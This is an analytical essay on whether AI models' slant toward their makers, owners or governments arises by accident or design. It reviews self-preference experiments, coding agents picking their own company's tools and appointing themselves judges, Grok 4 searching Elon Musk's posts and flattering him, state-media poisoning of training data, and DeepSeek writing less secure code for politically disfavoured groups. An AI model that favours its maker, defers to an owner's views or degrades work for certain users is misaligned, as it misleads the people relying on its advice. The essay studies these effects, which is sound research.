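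Skincare makes it easier to separate the effect of a brand's fame from developers' favoring of their own products, because the companies that train the leading models don't sell it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash choose among ten products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. The models recommended the well-known brand every time, compared with the 10% an even split would give. This advantage disappeared when a competitor's rating was better by less than a tenth of a star. Authoritative-sounding marketing, including made-up clinical evidence, helped a competitor about as much as an extra 0.17 rating points.

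Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had a commercial reason to plant this preference, so it is about the best available evidence that a strong slant toward one actor can arise without a plan. The preference is also brittle, which suggests that if the headphone assistant's bias came from fame alone, it should tip the choice between products of nearly equal quality and give way when a rival is clearly better. But the marketing results show that a seller can exploit this mechanism on purpose, as the investor hoped to do with his flattering reviews.

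### The name a model goes by

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries and found a preference that shifts to a different name when the model's own name changes. Fame can't explain that shift. Their basic method is a word-association task from psychology. A model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a mixed list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and has to write one of the names after each word. A model with no preference would favor its own name in about 50% of the pairings.

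The researchers first tested three chatbots through their public websites, with 80 queries per comparison. GPT-4o favored its own name over Gemini's in 98% of pairings, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored its own name over GPT's in 97%. The weakest of the six results was 87%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash against Claude. The researchers then repeated the GPT-4o test through the API, which lets other programs call a model directly, with 240 queries per comparison. There, GPT-4o favored its own name in 53% of pairings against Gemini and 51% against Claude, neither distinguishable from chance.

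The most likely difference between the website and the API was the system prompt. On the website, it apparently opens with a line identifying the model as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. The API adds no such line, and the models seemed unable to identify themselves correctly. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both readily answered Claude 2.0. So the researchers added one line to the system prompt, giving either the model's true identity or a rival's.

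| Share of GPT-4o's pairings that favor | Told it is ChatGPT | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT over Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| Sam Altman over Dario Amodei | 80% | 67% |

The true name restored the preference and the false name reversed it, for the companies as well as the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that under the name GPT its preference for Gemini over GPT dropped to roughly chance instead of reversing. The rows on chief executives reflect both fame and identity. Even under the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o paired Google's Pichai with pleasant words more often than OpenAI's Altman, but it treated Altman better under its own name than under another.

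Lehr and colleagues also invented a model called Kingo and a company, Ramp AI, that had supposedly trained it. Models given this identity strongly preferred Ramp AI to its real competitors. They couldn't have learned this preference from their training text, which doesn't mention the company.

The preference also appeared in the models' advice, though more weakly. The researchers posed as an executive hiring a marketing manager, and each candidate's profile praised one AI model and dismissed another. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o under its own name rated the pro-GPT candidate 5.17 and the pro-Gemini candidate 4.98. When assigned the Gemini identity, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12. Other trials asked about security software and a medical chatbot that ran on one model or the other. In 20 of the 24 tests, the models significantly favored the option that matched their assigned identity. The differences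 were often less than a quarter of a point, and it is uncertain how much they would sway a real hiring decision.

Lehr and colleagues call this "self-love", though they deny that the models are sentient. More plainly, the models link pleasant words to whatever name the prompt gives them. To test whether the models were only playing a role, the researchers told them to be neutral and unbiased, which changed little. This doesn't quite rule out role-playing, because a model could ignore the instruction and keep playing the role. But the same preference appeared when the researchers assigned no identity and replaced the names with "me" and "not me", which is harder to explain as role-playing.

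These are some of the most informative results on intent in this literature. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to favor OpenAI, a single sentence probably would not make it favor Google. The developer benefits because its website tells the model its true name, and it has an ordinary reason to do that, since users ask the chatbot what it is. The sentence is deliberate, but the favoritism looks like a side effect. The experiments don't show where the link between "me" and "good" came from. It may come from ordinary human writing, in which people tend to speak well of themselves, or from training that gives the assistant a confident manner. The experiments also don't rule out that someone at a developer welcomed the link.

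Newer models have since replaced all those in this study, so its percentages describe the products of 2025. Mike Pinkowish's *LLMs Play Favorites* describes a similar test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant at an invented company and had to choose one of four AI vendors: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Z.ai. The proposals were identical apart from the vendor's name, and Pinkowish rotated their order. In some of his more than 5,000 runs, he told the assistant, usually falsely, that one of the four vendors had created it, and this changed which vendor it recommended.

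More surprisingly, both OpenAI models still chose OpenAI at very high rates when Pinkowish didn't tell them who had created them. Either OpenAI's newer models learned their identity in training and didn't need to be told, or something else in their training favors the company. Pinkowish attributes such preferences to developers' choices about training data and about how to shape a model's judgment. Developers do make those choices, but not necessarily to win customers.

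In his runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first or last vendor on the list 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if order had no effect. This is technical bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, and it would help a particular company only if someone kept listing that company first or last. Anyone who tests for favoritism without shuffling the order can mistake this bias for loyalty.

### What raters reward

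The evidence is weakest for slant that comes from raters. Developers often use raters' judgments to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers automatically. Raters who work for a company may mark down an answer that disparages its products because they dislike it or find it rude, even if they don't want to promote anything. If they do this often enough, the assistant learns to describe the company more favorably than it deserves. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, because developers rarely publish the ratings.

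Reward models can pick up a political tilt that nobody asked for. Tech Trenches' *The Bias Lives in the Weights* describes TwinViews, a 2024 study of 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Reward models trained on true and false statements scored the left-leaning ones higher. The tilt remained after the researchers removed explicitly political examples from the training data, though they did not claim that training for truth had caused it. This is only an analogy for product favoritism, but the pattern to look for is similar: developers pursue a legitimate goal with data that also contain a slant they did not intend.

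The closest studied parallel to a model unintentionally favoring its developer's products is a model's preference for its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) had models choose between news summaries, one of which they had written. Some models could tell which summary was theirs, and those that did so more reliably tended to prefer their own more strongly. In one series, further training in recognition raised a model's accuracy from 63% to 90%, while its preference for its own summaries rose from 62% to 90%. The paper also reports a separate test in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference on one set of articles when the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author.

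Lehr and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation of the link between a model's recognizing its own work and preferring it. Training may give the model a preference for a certain style, which leads it both to write that way and to favor its own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which looks for ways to reduce this favoritism, focuses on the same two possible causes, the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of training.

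Authorship labels can also bias a model against AI-written text. *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025), an announcement from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, reports on a study in which 556 people and a panel of language models judged which of two texts better captured a given style. Both the people and the models tended to favor whichever text they believed a human had written, regardless of its quality. A model with a general bias toward AI would not do this, so taste in prose is a poor sign of loyalty to a company. That taste helps the developer only where the model's own text competes with someone else's, such as when a company uses the model to judge a contest between AI systems.

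### The software around the model

In coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code on its own, the software around the model is another possible source of slant. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 newsletter article, began with a joke in a university class. The instructor had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a "council" of five AI models that debate a question, led by a chairman. Claude Code always made Claude the chairman. The newsletter's researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, in about 3,600 decisions.

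In the researchers' first study, the agents graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality, randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favored code attributed to its own company, although an agent trying to flatter its maker could easily have done so. Both rated code slightly higher when it was attributed to a human, in line with the Princeton result.

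The agents did favor their makers when they had to choose a supplier. In 25 programming tasks, they had to complete a program that used an AI model, and the existing code didn't indicate which company's to use. Claude chose Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When the researchers then told each agent that the rival's kit was faster and better documented, citing invented figures, Codex mostly switched, while Claude stuck with Anthropic in 88% of runs. In another 30 scenarios, including certifying an election and arbitrating a contract, the agents had to appoint AI models as judges. Given a free choice, both almost always appointed their own model. When the prompt recommended the competitor, Codex complied, but Claude still appointed itself 92% of the time.

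The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.6 through the API, without Claude Code. It chose Anthropic's kit in 22% of runs and OpenAI's in most. With the invented evidence for OpenAI, the share of runs that chose Anthropic fell from 88% to 16%. With a recommendation for the competitor, the share in which Claude appointed itself judge fell from 92% to 7%.

Free Systems traces the difference to a registry of "skills" in Claude Code, which are packages of instructions the agent loads when they seem relevant. One skill covers Anthropic's API, and its description includes instructions on when to load it. In a reasoning trace from one of the tasks, Claude noted that the benchmarks seemed designed to push it toward OpenAI, then cited this skill's description and settled on Anthropic. The account is plausible but incomplete. Such a trace may not reveal what drove the choice, and there was no comparable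 trace for the appointment of judges. Running the model without Claude Code also removes everything else the wrapper supplies, including whatever tells the model that it is Claude. The experiments by Lehr and colleagues suggest that losing this information alone might account for part of the effect. Free Systems reports no matching test of Codex without its wrapper.

This case comes closest to a human decision, because someone at Anthropic wrote the skill. But according to Free Systems, the skill's description only sets the conditions for loading it and contains no instruction to prefer Anthropic. The author may simply have wanted to help programmers who use Anthropic's kit by giving them an agent that knows how it works. An employee might equally have expected the skill to win business and liked the idea. The experiment shows where the slant entered, but not what the author intended. Now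 that Free Systems has published the experiment, Anthropic can hardly claim not to know about the slant, but that matters for judging what the company does next, not how the slant arose.

An agent can lean toward its maker without running in that company's own wrapper. Catal and colleagues also had models build small ten-file projects inside OpenCode, an agent program not owned by any of the companies they compared. For nearly every model, the bias was larger than in single answers. It rose from 18.8 points to 39.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 12.2 to 30.8 for Nova Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had leaned away from Google in single answers, leaned toward it by 16.3 points.

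Early choices also influence later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service in the first file, which it did 76% of the time, Google made up 90% of the choices in later files on unrelated tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus picked its own company's service first in only 4.5% of runs, but when it did, it stayed with the company 78% of the time. A small initial tilt can therefore grow considerably without anyone strengthening it, because an agent tends to keep using what is already there.

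*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) shows how strong that tendency is. Four newer coding agents, two built on Claude models and two on OpenAI's, worked on projects where the code could be written in two equivalent ways. When a project gave no hint of which to use, they chose the same default in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed it, again in 359 of 360 runs. These choices were about things like how to name a field, so the result may not apply to the choice of vendor. If it does, tests without existing code overstate how often a company with established software would encounter the slant, which would mostly affect newcomers. A preference that yields to existing code looks more like a habit than an attempt to serve the maker's interests, although a planted loyalty could also stay dormant in most projects, as the politician model does in most conversations.

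## Unintended leaning toward an owner's or a state's views

A tilt in a model's opinions is harder to establish than a tilt toward a product, and its cause is more open to dispute. Shoppers can compare headphones on price and test scores, but no benchmark fixes how often a model should agree with its owner or with a government. Whether a slant exists, what caused it and whether anyone wanted it are separate questions, and the evidence may be much stronger on some than on others. Outsiders established that Grok 4, evidently the deployed example Kwon and colleagues had in mind, was slanted, and they found a plausible cause, but almost all the information about what its makers wanted comes from the makers.

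### Grok 4 and the views of its owner

xAI, an AI company owned by Elon Musk, released Grok 4, a version of its chatbot, on 9 July 2025. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and can search the web and Musk's social network, X, as it does so. The day after the release, the data scientist Jeremy Howard reported that when he asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer, it first went through Musk's posts on the subject. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for a question about the conflict referred to Musk's views.

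Others soon got the same result. The programmer Simon Willison bought an account and reproduced it on his first attempt, as he describes in his blog post *Grok* (2025). According to the log, Grok searched only for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, then answered "Israel". The news site TechCrunch saw Grok look up Musk's views on abortion and US immigration. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that Grok began with Musk's latest posts when asked about colonizing Mars, and that when asked about New York's mayoral election, it noted that a candidate's minimum wage plan "could conflict with Elon's vision".

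Grok's habit was not consistent, though. In AFP's tests, it left Musk out of most answers, and *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) notes that a question about the best type of mango did not trigger the searches. In one run Willison found, Grok got the same question about Israel and Palestine, searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's, and answered "Palestine". So Grok often consulted its owner's views on contentious subjects, but how much this changed its answers is less certain, since measuring that would require asking the same questions with Musk's posts blocked.

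Willison found no mention of Musk in Grok's system prompt, which Grok would repeat to anyone who asked, or in the instructions for its search tool. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, which is close to the opposite of what it did. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. Grok responded differently when Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported. It ran five searches and gave him a long table of arguments on both sides, although he had again asked for one word.

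Willison thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended". His guess fits Lehr and colleagues' finding that a single line naming a model's maker changed which company the model favored. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line from Grok's reasoning that is also consistent with his guess: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

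xAI first responded inside the prompt itself. In a comment that The Decoder reported on 13 July, the company wrote that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers, Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". It added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July it gave a public explanation, which Willison reproduced. Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but since it knew that it was Grok 4 by xAI, it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

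A line in a prompt can suppress a behavior in one product, but it doesn't change the model's weights. xAI doesn't appear to have announced that it finished the promised fix to the model.

Outsiders could inspect the searches, the citations and the wording of the prompts, but they depend on xAI for the rest. xAI's account of why the model did this agrees with Willison's, but both may rest on the same reasoning logs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Only xAI can confirm that nobody trained Grok to defer to Musk. The Decoder noted that, at the time, xAI had not published the kind of document in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe a model's training and testing.

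There is decent reason to doubt that anyone planned for Grok to follow Musk covertly, since a planner would probably not have let it log the searches where any user could read them. But someone's wishes could have shaped the behavior without a plan to make Grok look up Musk's posts. PolitiFact reports that Musk had promised for weeks to overhaul Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media", and Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* describes him as fairly open about "fixing" answers he dislikes. If staff retrain a model until its politics please the owner, they may reward agreement with him, and the model could learn a more general rule than they intended. The owner would then have wanted a result and left the method to others, like the sales director at the headphone company. No public evidence shows that this happened at xAI, and nobody outside the company has the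 training records that would rule it out.

Two earlier episodes make it harder to rely on the company's word alone. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's published prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Someone wrote that instruction, so someone intended the favoritism. xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and insisted that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Fortune, 2025). xAI withdrew the instruction after users pointed it out. In April, testers found that Grok no longer criticized the two men as sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company was steering the model by other means, such as further fine-tuning. That is possible, but a new version of the model or a change in what it finds on X could have had the same effect.

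In November 2025 the slant took a cruder form. MobileSyrup (2025) reported that when a journalist asked Grok to name the single greatest person in history, it chose Musk. It also rated him fitter than LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and a better fighter than Mike Tyson. The answers then vanished from X, and Engadget concluded in *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* that xAI was deleting them. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", meaning questions worded to push it into saying things it otherwise would not. The Daily Beast objected that many of the questions had been open-ended. Henry Moore of the British broadcaster LBC reported that by the Friday of that week, Grok had stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people.

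Musk's explanation could be tested. If leading questions caused the praise, the same questions about another billionaire should have produced similar praise, and neutral questions should have produced little. Without that comparison, the explanation remains a claim by the man who received the praise. The July prompt line would not have prevented the praise, since it told Grok not to borrow Musk's opinions, and a model can flatter someone without adopting his opinions. The July and November episodes both favored Musk, but they may well have different causes.

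### A state's words in the training text

A government that controls its press can tilt a model toward its views even if it neither owns nor regulates the model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in six studies, most of them on China.

The researchers started with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that the central government had directed papers to publish, and the other held 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is roughly 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that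 mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the state's wording.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models for traces of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase typical of such media and checked whether it could supply the next ten. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web pages.

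Finding such text in a model's training data doesn't prove that it changes the model's answers. To test this, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese, and further trained separate copies on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, a copy gave an answer more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time.

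| Additional training text (64,000 documents) | Gist of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Random Chinese web pages | Yes, with a unitary system under the Communist Party |
| State-controlled news that the government had not scripted | No, the system is a hybrid |
| News that the government had scripted | No, China is a democracy |

The unscripted news articles covered similar topics on similar dates to the scripted ones, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the script, not from Chinese news in general.

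Because a model relies on text in the language of the question, the effect should be stronger in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers and had nine research assistants pick the one friendlier to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. The researchers also examined 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to give answers more favorable to the government in the local language than in English.

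The last result is only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may think better of that country regardless of censorship. Waight and colleagues admit that no single study is decisive. They also don't know how closely their training experiment matches what companies do. The commercial models were old by the time the paper appeared, but the researchers' project page, also titled *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, includes a replication of three of the studies with newer models. All six results together would be hard to explain without some influence from state media.

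Whether anyone intended the slant is a separate question. OpenAI and Anthropic had no evident reason to please Beijing, and the Chinese officials who wrote the scripts were addressing Chinese readers. Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning but say it "does not necessarily require intent", and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. That belief is reasonable, but they studied text rather than anyone's plans, so they did not measure intent.

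Russia has probably used the same mechanism intentionally, like the investor with his flattering headphone reviews, but at the scale of a state. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built to serve European languages more evenly, discusses the Pravda network, a group of sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that the network's apparent purpose was to flood training data rather than to reach human readers.

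TildeOpen's developers filtered out Russian state propaganda and believe they were the first to do this for a language model. One of their reasons is that Russia's laws against "LGBT propaganda" leave the Russian-language web one-sided, even in text that no official wrote. Filtering can't fully correct this slant because it doesn't add the text that the laws kept people from writing.

The exposure also varies greatly by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, puts the share of state media in web data at up to 17.8% for Uyghur, a language with little other text online. In English crawls, the share of state media pages that came from outlets whose editorial line the state controls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The paper also found that a model's answers can differ between languages when it looks up state media while answering,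 so this slant can enter through a search tool even if the training data were free of it.

### Political drift from raters, and the creators' worldview

Feedback training can shift a model's politics even when nobody mentions politics to the raters. Suppose a company asks raters to prefer careful, considerate answers, and they compare two equally polite answers about immigration. If the raters share a background, slightly more of them, say 55 of 100, may find one answer more considerate. The reward model learns to score that kind of answer a little higher, and training then pushes the assistant toward whatever scores highest. The assistant can end up giving that kind of answer nearly every time, even though 45 of the 100 raters preferred the other.

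*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found early evidence of such drift in Anthropic's models. Feedback training was meant to make them helpful and harmless, but models given more of it also expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of groups of Americans. Models without feedback training were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, whereas OpenAI's models with such training were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The two sets of models differed in more than rater feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the raters' influence. The reward-model study mentioned earlier suggests that raters aren't necessary for a leftward tilt, because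 training on plain true and false statements also produced one.

More recently, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do political opinions transfer between western languages?*, pushed models to the left or right with preference data written only in English. The models' opinions shifted almost uniformly across the five Western languages tested, whereas the effect of state media was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share its characters. If this contrast holds more widely, it could serve as a rough guide to where a slant came from. A slant confined to one language probably came from text in that language, while one that appears in every language more likely came from later training. Because Weeber and her colleagues shifted the models on purpose, their result shows how a slant would spread but not how often one arises by accident.

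In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked popular models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analyzed the moral judgments in the descriptions. Models from different regions judged the figures differently. American models differed among themselves on progressive values, roughly in line with popular opinion about their makers, while some Chinese models were oriented toward the world and others toward China. Many people read these results as evidence of intent, but that reading is complicated by the fact that companies differ in their data and raters as well as their politics.

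The study shows a slant and links it to the model's creator, but the link could have several causes. The same model gave different judgments in different languages, which suggests that the training text plays a part. Text is less likely to explain the differences among American models, because the companies that make them draw on much the same English-language web. Those differences more likely come from choices made later in training, which could be shaped by a founder's political wishes, a safety team's idea of a respectful answer, or the pool of people a contractor hired as raters.

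### Where a government asks for the slant

China's rules make it much easier to tell whether a slant is intended. Article 4 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, requires services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbids content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A Chinese developer whose chatbot sidesteps questions about Tiananmen Square is therefore doing roughly what a published law requires. The OECD's log of AI incidents includes a report on DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of a Chinese model that strategically avoids politically sensitive topics. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) treats this avoidance as regulatory compliance.

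The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, reported on 30 September 2025 that three DeepSeek models had echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models had. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 did this in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. In December, CAISI published a similar test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It used a larger set of questions, and the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with fewer still in Spanish and Arabic.

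CAISI is not a neutral judge. Its DeepSeek announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and any government makes a political judgment when it decides which narratives are misleading. The gap between languages could also be unintended, since Waight and colleagues found that American models lean the same way in Chinese. But a fourfold difference from American models is more than one would expect from Chinese web text alone, unless DeepSeek used much more of it, and the law gives DeepSeek a motive to train the slant deliberately.

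Tom Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) compares the two best-known cases. The two models' answers show a similar slant, but the evidence about intention differs. A public rule calls for DeepSeek's slant, while the company behind Grok has said publicly that it did not want Grok's.

Even an intended slant can have unintended consequences. The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes, running the model directly to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app. Researchers combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of irrelevant details about the customer, for example that it was a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second AI model rated the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also rated,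 it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt contained no political or other contextual details. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt placed an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%. Luck probably inflated it somewhat, since the rate comes from only 68 of 250 answers and the jump seems to be the largest among the 121 variations. The evidence is stronger for the general pattern that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases it planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then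 said it could not assist, so the refusal came from the model's weights and not from an outside filter.

It looks like someone wanted the refusals, or at least wanted the model to avoid the subject. CrowdStrike doubts that anyone wanted the insecure code. It says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but hypothesizes that if DeepSeek trained the model to follow the party's line, the model may have come to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association may make its work worse in general. CrowdStrike likens this to emergent misalignment. The hypothesis is plausible partly because planting insecure code would be a poor way to attack Uyghur groups. The flaws would leave a group's website open to any thief, and would help the Chinese government only if its hackers happened to look.

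Testing the hypothesis would take two copies of the same model, one with the political training and one without it, and a comparison of the code they write. Outsiders can't do this for DeepSeek because they have only the finished model. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it would be useful for other laboratories to repeat its test, and it published its method in enough detail for them to do so.

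The American government has meanwhile been publishing less information. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but gave no results on party narratives. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that such results "are no longer being published".

Independent research suggests that slant does not pass reliably from one model to another through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one of DeepSeek's open models denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Yet when CrowdStrike tested a smaller model distilled from R1,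 it found the same biases in code as in the original, often in a more extreme form. The outcome probably depends on which answers the distillers used and which model they started from. Someone who distills a model to get a cheaper programmer may therefore preserve a government's preferences, or remove them, without intending to.

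## When an unintended slant would amount to a loyalty

A model that repeats a government's talking points may have learned only some phrases. The same answers could come from a planted loyalty, one-sided text on the web or training meant to satisfy a regulator. So we can't tell from the answers alone whether the model is loyal to that government. Knowing where they came from wouldn't quite settle it either, because it also matters what the model would do if circumstances changed.

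### Loyalty, liking and habit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, which John Kleinig revised in April 2026, describes loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake. A loyal person accepts that protecting the interests of whoever they are loyal to may require sacrifice. The attachment can be to something bad, such as a gang. Strong feelings usually come with loyalty, but Kleinig doesn't think they constitute it. Loyalty depends on whether someone stays and acts when leaving would be easier, so a lawyer can be loyal to a client without being fond of him.

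Liking and habit fall short of loyalty. One shopper likes a brand of headphones but will drop it when a better one appears, and another buys the same brand every time because he has never looked at the others. Both help the maker, but neither would put up with anything for its sake. Kleinig imagines an alumnus who gives $100 million to his old university, and notes that an outside philanthropist could give the same sum without any loyalty to the place. The gift alone therefore doesn't show whether the donor is loyal.

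Simon Keller's book *The limits of loyalty* (2007) gives motive more weight. Reviewing it in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kleinig quotes Keller's definition of loyalty as taking something's side from a motive that is partly emotional, responds to the thing itself, and refers to a special relationship the loyal person believes she has with it. Kleinig objects that the emotion is optional and that conduct should come first. His version is easier to apply to AI, because we can observe a model's conduct but don't know how to establish whether it has emotions. But Keller's special relationship is also useful, because it distinguishes an assistant that favors a company as its own maker, and so responds to something like a relationship, from one that favors the company because its name is famous.

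Keller and Kleinig also disagree about belief. Keller thinks that being a good friend may require thinking better of someone than the evidence supports. Kleinig calls this a distortion of loyalty, and says a loyal friend can see the evidence clearly and still be careful about when to mention it. Their disagreement matters for AI because many of the experiments on favoritism measure whether a model's opinion of a company is higher than the evidence warrants.

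Neither definition requires that anyone planned the loyalty. Kleinig observes that loyalties to family, country and religion often develop almost without our noticing, and that some writers treat the fact that they are unchosen as the mark of loyalty. He also doubts that loyalty would be discredited if it began as a survival mechanism, since it need not still resemble what it was at first. If this is true of people, a disposition that training produced by accident could also be a loyalty.

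A harder question is whether "loyalty" applies to anything that can't reflect on its attachments. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued that a dog distracted by a burglar's steak is badly trained but has not betrayed its owner. Keller accepts that dogs can be loyal although they cannot be disloyal, while Kleinig suspects that whatever is incapable of disloyalty is also incapable of full loyalty. Today's models are probably no more capable of either than dogs. But calling any AI model loyal stretches the word in this way, whether or not someone planted the disposition, so this gives no reason to treat accidental cases differently.

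### What the model would have to represent

Kwon's post comparing loyalties with backdoors says that a loyal model must represent who the beneficiary is and what their interests are, and must be disposed to advance those interests across contexts. To "represent" something here is to hold information about it in a form that can affect what the model does. An ordinary backdoor needs none of this, because the attacker has chosen the trigger and the response in advance. *Loyal Agents* (2026), on training AI agents to protect the people they act for, takes a similar view of open loyalty. It calls loyalty relational, because the model has to judge whose interests it is acting for.

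A commenter on Kwon's post pointed out that the first two conditions take almost no work to meet when the beneficiary is well known. Any large model already contains information about who the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave. The model would need further information only for a beneficiary like an invented pipefitters' union. Kwon conceded that the post had been imprecise about this, but maintained that getting a model to act on such information reliably is still the hard part.

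I think Kwon's reply is right, and it makes the third condition the important one.

A model will know a great deal about its developer and its developer's chief executive, so finding this knowledge inside it is no evidence of loyalty. Forethought suggests that researchers who examine a model's internals should ask whether it gives one entity a "special action-guiding status" that comparable entities lack, but admits that such a status may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge.

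The LessWrong post that sorts hidden motives by origin and content sets a lower bar. It lists three ways a loyalty might show. The model might promote the beneficiary's interests even against other people's. It might work harder, or drop its usual restrictions, when a task appears to come from the beneficiary. Or it might flatter the beneficiary, overrate them, or trust their word too much. A model can do all of the last group without any information about what the beneficiary wants. By that standard Grok 4 would qualify, since it treated its owner's posts as an authority.

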